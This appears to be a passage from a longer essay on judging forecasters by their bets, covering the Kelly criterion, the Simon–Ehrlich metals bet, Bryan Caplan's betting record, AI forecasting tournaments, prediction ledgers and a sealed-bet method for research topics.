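Some forecasters follow a rule called "bet or update", which says that a person offered a bet should either accept it or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, explains in *Kelly Bet or Update?* that the rule reconciles two attitudes to disagreement. People who think others are as reasonable as they are can move towards their opponents' views, and people who trust their own judgment can put up money. Declining a bet is therefore reasonable for someone who has changed their mind. Only people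 who decline and keep the same beliefs break the rule, and even they may have declined because they doubt that the other side will pay.

When someone declines a bet, an observer can't easily tell whether the offer made them think the event more or less likely. The commenter who wrote the original post on the rule gives an example with a million doors, one of which hides a pot of gold. The host picks the right door and two others at random, points to one of the three, and offers an even one-dollar bet that the gold is behind it. A player who knows his method should refuse, since she would lose two times out of three, but her probability for that door should rise from one in a million to one in three. Another reader objected that she learns this from the pointing and not from the bet. That is true, but outside puzzles, offering a bet usually also points to a possibility, so someone who turns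 down an even bet on AGI by 2030 may take the idea more seriously than they did before the offer.

People can also update too much. In a comment on Rischel's *Bets and updating* (2019), Gwern points out that people who update too little will lose money to the better informed, while those who abandon their views whenever somebody offers five cents are very easy to fool.

Demski's main proposal is about the size of the stake. The Kelly criterion is a formula for making a sum of money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. It recommends staking this fraction of the total:

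f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is the bettor's probability of winning and q is the probability at which they would break even. A person with $50,000 in savings who bets $100 at even odds is staking what the formula recommends for someone 50.1% sure of winning. Demski concludes that, in terms of expected value, small bets are almost like no bets at all. By the same formula, Abramovitch's 96% confidence that the AI market would not crash called for staking 76% of his savings at the odds he got.

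Hardly anyone bets like that, and Demski admits it seems too risky to him too. He suggests setting aside a separate fund of perhaps $100. His readers gave better reasons for caution. One showed that staking a quarter of the recommended sum is the same as giving your own estimate a weight of 25% and the odds on offer a weight of 75%, so a small stake can be a way of updating towards the other side. Others noted that the formula suits bets that are independent and settle quickly, whereas bets on AI timelines tie up money for years, and someone who makes several will tend to win or lose them all together. A modest stake is therefore weak evidence that a bettor is sincere, and it doesn't suggest that they are insincere.

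### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of five metals

The most famous public bet between academics shows how little one result can prove. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that population growth would bring catastrophe. The economist Julian Simon thought raw materials would become cheaper, and offered to bet Ehrlich on any of them, over any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and his colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

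The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper when adjusted for inflation. Chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, a drop of about 40% in real terms. Tin lost more than two thirds of its real value. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The payment depended on how far prices moved, so the bet didn't imply a probability in the way most AI bets do. Simon could win at most $1,000, but his possible losses were unlimited. If he had seen an 80% chance that the basket would fall to $700 and a 20% chance that it would triple, he would have expected to lose $160 on average, even though he was likely to win. By accepting, he showed that he expected the average price to fall, which is a stronger claim than saying it would probably fall.

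Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski tested the Simon–Ehrlich bet on periods throughout 1900–2008 and reported in 2010 that Simon would have won 38.4% of the time. They ranked the 1980s among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich's side. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. But the economist Mark Perry found that an inflation-adjusted index of commodity prices had trended downwards from 1934 to 2013, and concluded that Simon was more right than lucky.

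The 38.4% figure is imprecise because neighbouring periods share most of their years, and a century contains only about ten separate decades. It still gives a rough idea of how strongly Simon's win supports his theory. If the theory gave him an 80% chance of winning in any decade, his win favours it over the historical frequency by 0.8 / 0.384, or about two to one. That is roughly one bit of evidence, the same as Yudkowsky got from the olympiad gold, and far too little to settle an argument about whether the planet's resources limit growth.

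The metals were also a poor measure of what the two men disagreed about. Ehrlich later wrote that he cared more about renewable resources but had accepted the bet anyway. When Simon wanted to bet again, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including warmer years, less farmland per person and smaller fish catches. Simon refused. He said it was like predicting that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, for a net loss of $7,000, but his refusal was reasonable because his own theory predicted some of these changes. For example, farmers who grow more on each field need less land per person.

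In 1996, Simon made another bet, that timber would get cheaper over five years. After one year, he expected to lose and paid his opponent. Anyone who judged his predictions only by his bet on metals would have missed this.

### Caplan's winning streak

Bryan Caplan argues that readers should look at betting records instead of single bets. In *What a Bet Shows* he compares one bet to a tennis match, which a weaker player can win by luck, and a betting record to a ranking. He had won 14 out of 14 by then and thought even ten out of ten would almost certainly show superior knowledge and judgment. He later announced his twentieth win (Econlib 2020), and he had 24 when Barnett challenged him to the exam bet.

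If each bet had been a coin toss, twenty straight wins would have been a one-in-a-million event. But Caplan wasn't tossing coins. Writing at Econlib, Scott Sumner said that he would have taken the same side in most of the bets, because it was usually the more sensible one, and would have expected to win about 16 of the 20. The streak looks very different depending on how easy the bets were:

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning 20 in a row | Chance of winning 24 in a row |
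|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 17 million |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 8% |
| 95% | 36% | 29% |

Even by Sumner's standard, Caplan did extraordinarily well. But the most natural explanation for his streak is that he usually had at least a 90% chance of winning. For example, in 2007 he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a long-shot candidate, would not become the next president (Caplan 2016). Winning that bet is almost no evidence that he predicts well. Other bets were much harder, such as his 2008 bet that petrol prices would fall sharply over ten years. Sumner thinks Caplan might have lost that bet if American producers had not learned to extract oil from shale.

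Caplan also chooses whom to bet against. One of Sumner's readers said this makes his wins less impressive than beating a market or a consensus of experts, because he can look for the silliest predictions online. Another replied that the bets are still useful, because pundits get attention for bold, vague forecasts and Caplan makes them write down something precise, which usually turns out to be much milder. His opponent in a bet on the European Union had expected it to break up, but the terms required only one large country to leave by the end of 2019. Caplan won by a month, as Britain left on 31 January 2020. If Britain had left on time, he would have lost even though the EU had not broken up.

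In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan rejects the suggestion that he wins by just taking the consensus view, the one a betting market would take. He thinks the consensus on interesting questions tends to be "innumerate and paranoid", and that the explanation is circular because somebody still has to work out what a market would think when there isn't one. His reply is fair, since spotting bad odds is a real skill. He published his open bets along with the finished ones, so he couldn't quietly drop the losers, but readers can't see how many offers he turned down.

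His record doesn't show that he is well calibrated, though. He rarely attached a probability to his bets. If he privately gave himself a 75% chance of winning each one, winning all 24 suggests he was badly underconfident. A calibrated bettor who takes some risky bets at good odds should lose fairly often.

Caplan did take one such bet, and he is losing it. In 2014 he bet the economist Yoram Bauman that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Caplan had asked for odds of two to one and got three to one, staking $333.33 against $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. According to Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (2026), Caplan will win only if the remaining four years are more than 1.2°C colder than the previous eleven. Losing wouldn't show that he had been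 unreasonable, because at those odds the bet could be worth taking even if he thought he would probably lose.

Bauman had also proposed an "exploding bet", in which the stakes would double every year until somebody gave in, but Caplan declined. After ten years, a $1,000 stake would have grown to more than $1 million. Such a bet is a clever way to discourage people from holding on to a hopeless position, but it would also let the richer side frighten the other into conceding.

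Caplan's other likely loss is his exam bet with Barnett. He built his streak largely by betting that dramatic change wouldn't happen, but in both of these bets he bet against a trend that continued. His record in politics and economics is therefore a poor guide to his judgment about AI, where the main question is how long a trend will last.

### Tournaments and markets

Forecasting tournaments ask everyone the same questions, which avoids the problem of bettors choosing their opponents. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters gave probabilities for catastrophes and AI milestones. In 2025 the institute compared their answers with what had happened.

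Superforecasters and experts in the field both badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI actually reached on three benchmarks, including the MATH and MMLU tests in Barnett's bet, and the experts gave 21% to 44%.

Christiano lost the olympiad bet by underestimating AI, but his 8% was close to the experts' figure and more than three times the superforecasters'. A bet between two people can only rank them against each other, so the loser may still have predicted better than nearly everyone who didn't bet.

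The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions about world events, and it was no better a guide to their accuracy on AI than Caplan's was to his. But the four surprises probably all happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. The institute also found no clear relationship between accuracy on these short-term questions and opinions about the long-term risk of extinction. This suggests that a bet on exam scores may not show whose views on that risk to trust.

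The tournament produced some results to check, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that the study of AGI timelines as a whole lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration. Most of the public bets are also unresolved, because their deadlines are years away.

Tournament participants usually don't stake their own money, and it isn't clear how much this matters. In 2004 Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared a real-money and a play-money prediction market on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. Two years later Rosenbloom and Notz found that real money did better on questions outside sport. One possible reason for the 2004 result is that traders can't buy influence in a play-money market, so those with the most to spend are the ones who have predicted well. In a real-money market, a rich trader with poor judgment can move the price for quite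 a while.

A market has an advantage over a private bet because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it. Sumner agreed with a reader that Caplan's record would be more impressive if he had earned it in large financial markets, where he couldn't pick his opponents.

### Ledgers of public predictions

Many prominent forecasters never bet or enter tournaments, but other people can still score their predictions. The 15 August issue of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 well-known predictions about AI. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. The four misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

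A ledger can cover people like Musk who ignore offers to bet, because it doesn't require their consent. But those people haven't agreed to the grading criteria either. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. The ledger's editors count this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but weaker evidence against his forecast that the software would read scans better than radiologists. The editors also opened the entry in June 2026, long after the outcome was clear. A bet would have given Hinton the chance to object to the measure in 2016, and he might have done so.

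The one success is just as hard to grade. The ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025, but he had said only that the chance was at least 16%, and he thought a gold unlikely. He deserves credit for giving it twice the probability Christiano did, which a hit-or-miss grade can't reflect. The overall score of one in five also doesn't measure how reliable AI forecasters are, because the editors set out to collect the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average.

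### Sealed bets and the base rate

Caplan's critics were in effect asking how well someone else would have done with the same choice of bets. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, builds that comparison into the rules. The paper, published in October, covers medical research, not AI timelines. Each year, a program at Gracia's company lists 20 topics that it predicts will grow quickly. These are bets only in a loose sense, since they involve no opponent and no money, but the method would work for other forecasts.

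Before anyone can know the result, Gracia fixes the date, the full set of candidate topics, the rule for judging them, and the comparison with chance. A topic succeeds if the number of papers on it per year triples within three years and reaches at least 100. It fails if the number drops by 30% or more. Any other result counts as neither.

In a test on past data, the program filled 120 places on its lists, with 85 successes and 3 failures. The value of that depends entirely on the comparison:

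| How the 120 topics were chosen | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| At random from the program's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the program | 85 | 3 |
| Perfect foresight | 114 | – |

The program looks 47 times better than chance when measured against all topics, and about three times better when measured against its own candidates. Gracia rightly uses the tougher comparison, because most of the apparent skill comes from deciding which topics to consider. Sumner's guess that he would have won 16 of Caplan's 20 bets is an informal version of the same idea.

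Gracia also measured the benefit of hindsight. On an earlier version of the test, the company got 88 successes when it chose the best combination of methods after seeing the scores, and 82 when it ran the same procedure blind. Bettors have the same advantage, which nobody measures, when they explain afterwards which of their predictions mattered.

The test on past data is still weak evidence, because the company developed the program with those results in front of it and hasn't published how the program works. The real trial consists of six lists whose results nobody knows yet. Gracia keeps the lists secret but has published a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single character in the file would produce a different code, so readers will be able to confirm that nobody has altered the lists. (A fingerprint only proves that a list existed on a certain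 date, as Gracia says, not that it is any good.)

For his secret bet on the origin of COVID-19, Alexander could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms in 2024 and the terms themselves in 2026. The forecasters would not have known the terms in the meantime, and readers would later have had evidence beyond his word of what he had agreed to. He would only have needed to add random characters to the file before fingerprinting it, so that nobody could find the terms by checking guesses against the fingerprint.

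Gracia has also written down what each possible result will mean. If the lists match the results of the test on past data, the test was fair. If they beat chance by a smaller margin, the test was too optimistic. If they don't beat chance, the earlier success was an illusion, and Gracia promises to publish that result as well. Few of the AI bettors have done anything similar, although Christiano came close when he estimated in advance how much a gold medal would change his views on AI timelines. Gracia will judge five of the lists in early 2029 and the last in early 2030.
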